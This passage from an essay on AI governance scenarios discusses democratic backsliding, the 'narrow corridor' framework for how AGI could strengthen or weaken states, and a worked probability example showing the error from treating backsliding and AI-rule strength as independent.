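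The two backsliding futures may not last a whole scenario. Nord and colleagues counted 44 countries as becoming more autocratic in 2025. Of these, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those 28 are no longer democracies. A scenario that keeps a country backsliding for ten years should explain why its democracy neither recovers nor breaks down. If its democracy does break down, China's rules become a better guide to how it would govern AI than Slovakia's.

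### A state that is too strong or too weak

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes two ways in which AGI could end a free society. It uses the framework of Acemoglu and Robinson's *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), in which liberty survives only where the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to restrain the state. AGI could push a society out of this corridor toward a "despotic Leviathan", a state that overpowers society, or an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to protect anyone.

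The corridor is narrow because state and society both keep trying to gain power, and because new technology can shift the balance between them from outside. Democracies adapted to industrialization, for example, with social insurance and collective bargaining. Bullock and colleagues treat AGI as the next such shift and examine how it could affect government decision-making.

AGI could push a country toward despotism by making enforcement perfect. Many laws are tolerable only because officials overlook small breaches. Human drivers often roll slowly through stop signs, but in 2022 American regulators had Tesla recall driving software that did the same, because software makes every breach visible. An AI that watched all camera footage could apply the same strictness to people. If agencies also replaced their staff with one central system, a few people could decide how strictly to treat everyone.

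The opposite danger arises if citizens, companies and criminals adopt AGI faster than the government does. They could build financial structures that no tax inspector understands, and billions of AI agents could generate more activity than the state can follow. Bullock argues in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI* that bad actors will outmaneuver a government that adopts AI too slowly, while one that adopts it too fast without safeguards invites surveillance.

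Under this framework, AI rules on companies strengthen the state, and they protect liberty only if courts, the press and voters stay strong too. The framework fits less well when a state is both despotic and absent. For example, a government might be unable to refuse its largest AI companies anything and still use their products against its critics. Backsliding can also leave a state weak. Nord and colleagues do not attribute Peru's decline to an overbearing president, and the country went through seven presidents after the decline began in 2021. Peru has had an AI law since 2023, but a government that changes so often will struggle to enforce it.

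Two axes describe such cases better than one line from too weak to too strong. Acemoglu and Robinson's diagram uses the power of the state and the power of civil society. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) tries to turn this diagram into data by asking AI models to score countries from 0 to 10 on both axes for each period from 1789 to 2020. Scenario writers could extend a country's path into the future. But the models have already learned the theory, so their scores may repeat the book's argument instead of testing it. When asked about Britain in 1829–1838, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 added that Acemoglu and Robinson use this era as an example of movement within the corridor.

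Bullock and colleagues recommend privacy tools, human review of automated decisions and AI systems that consult citizens. Most of these measures require a government that wants to be restrained. Privacy tools such as encryption are a partial exception, because citizens can adopt them on their own, although the state can still ban them.

### The cost of treating the axes as independent

Suppose that a democracy has a 30 percent chance of backsliding by 2032. If it remains stable, the chance of strong AI governance is 40 percent. If it backslides, the chance is 20 percent, because weakened courts and watchdogs can no longer make rules stick. These figures are as illustrative as the yearly risks used earlier. The overall chance of strong governance is:

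0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.34

The probability of "backsliding, strong rules" is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 percent. Treating the axes as independent would give 0.3 × 0.34, or 10.2 percent.

Democratic backsliding could instead make strong AI governance more likely. A leader who rules by emergency decree may find it easier to impose controls on AI companies than a divided legislature would. If strong governance has a 60 percent chance under backsliding, its overall chance rises to 46 percent, and the combination of backsliding and strong governance becomes three times as likely as under the earlier assumption.

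| Combination | Backsliding weakens rules | Same total, axes independent | Emergency rule brings controls | Same total, axes independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, strong rules | 28% | 23.8% | 28% | 32.2% |
| Stable, weak rules | 42% | 46.2% | 42% | 37.8% |
| Backsliding, strong rules | 6% | 10.2% | 18% | 13.8% |
| Backsliding, weak rules | 24% | 19.8% | 12% | 16.2% |

Independence puts every cell wrong by 4.2 percentage points in both versions, but in opposite directions. With b for the probability of backsliding and d for the gap between the two chances of strong governance, the error is:

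b × (1 − b) × d = 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.042

An error of this size matters most for the least likely combination of outcomes. In the first version, assuming that backsliding and the strength of AI rules are independent makes backsliding with strong rules look 1.7 times as likely as it is, and understates the risk of backsliding with weak rules.

The two versions also have opposite implications for whether a country with strong AI governance is likely to have backslid. Learning only that a country has strong AI governance in 2032 would lower an observer's estimate of the probability that it has backslid from 30 to 18 percent (6 ÷ 34) in the first version, but raise it from 30 to 39 percent (18 ÷ 46) in the second.

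Both versions can be right if they measure different things. Suppose 60 percent of backsliding governments control AI companies firmly, but only a third of those also accept limits on their own use of AI. Then 20 percent have strong governance in the full sense, as in the first version. The American record so far fits this reading.

The calculation doesn't show which factor causes the other. Weak courts can make AI rules unenforceable, but weak limits on surveillance can also help a leader weaken the courts. If the second effect is large, a law restraining police use of AI would lower the 30 percent chance of backsliding, and a scenario writer who fixed that chance before choosing the AI rules would miss the benefit. The simplest remedy is to treat only the rules on companies as a separate axis and let the limits on the state's own use of AI change with the regime during the scenario.
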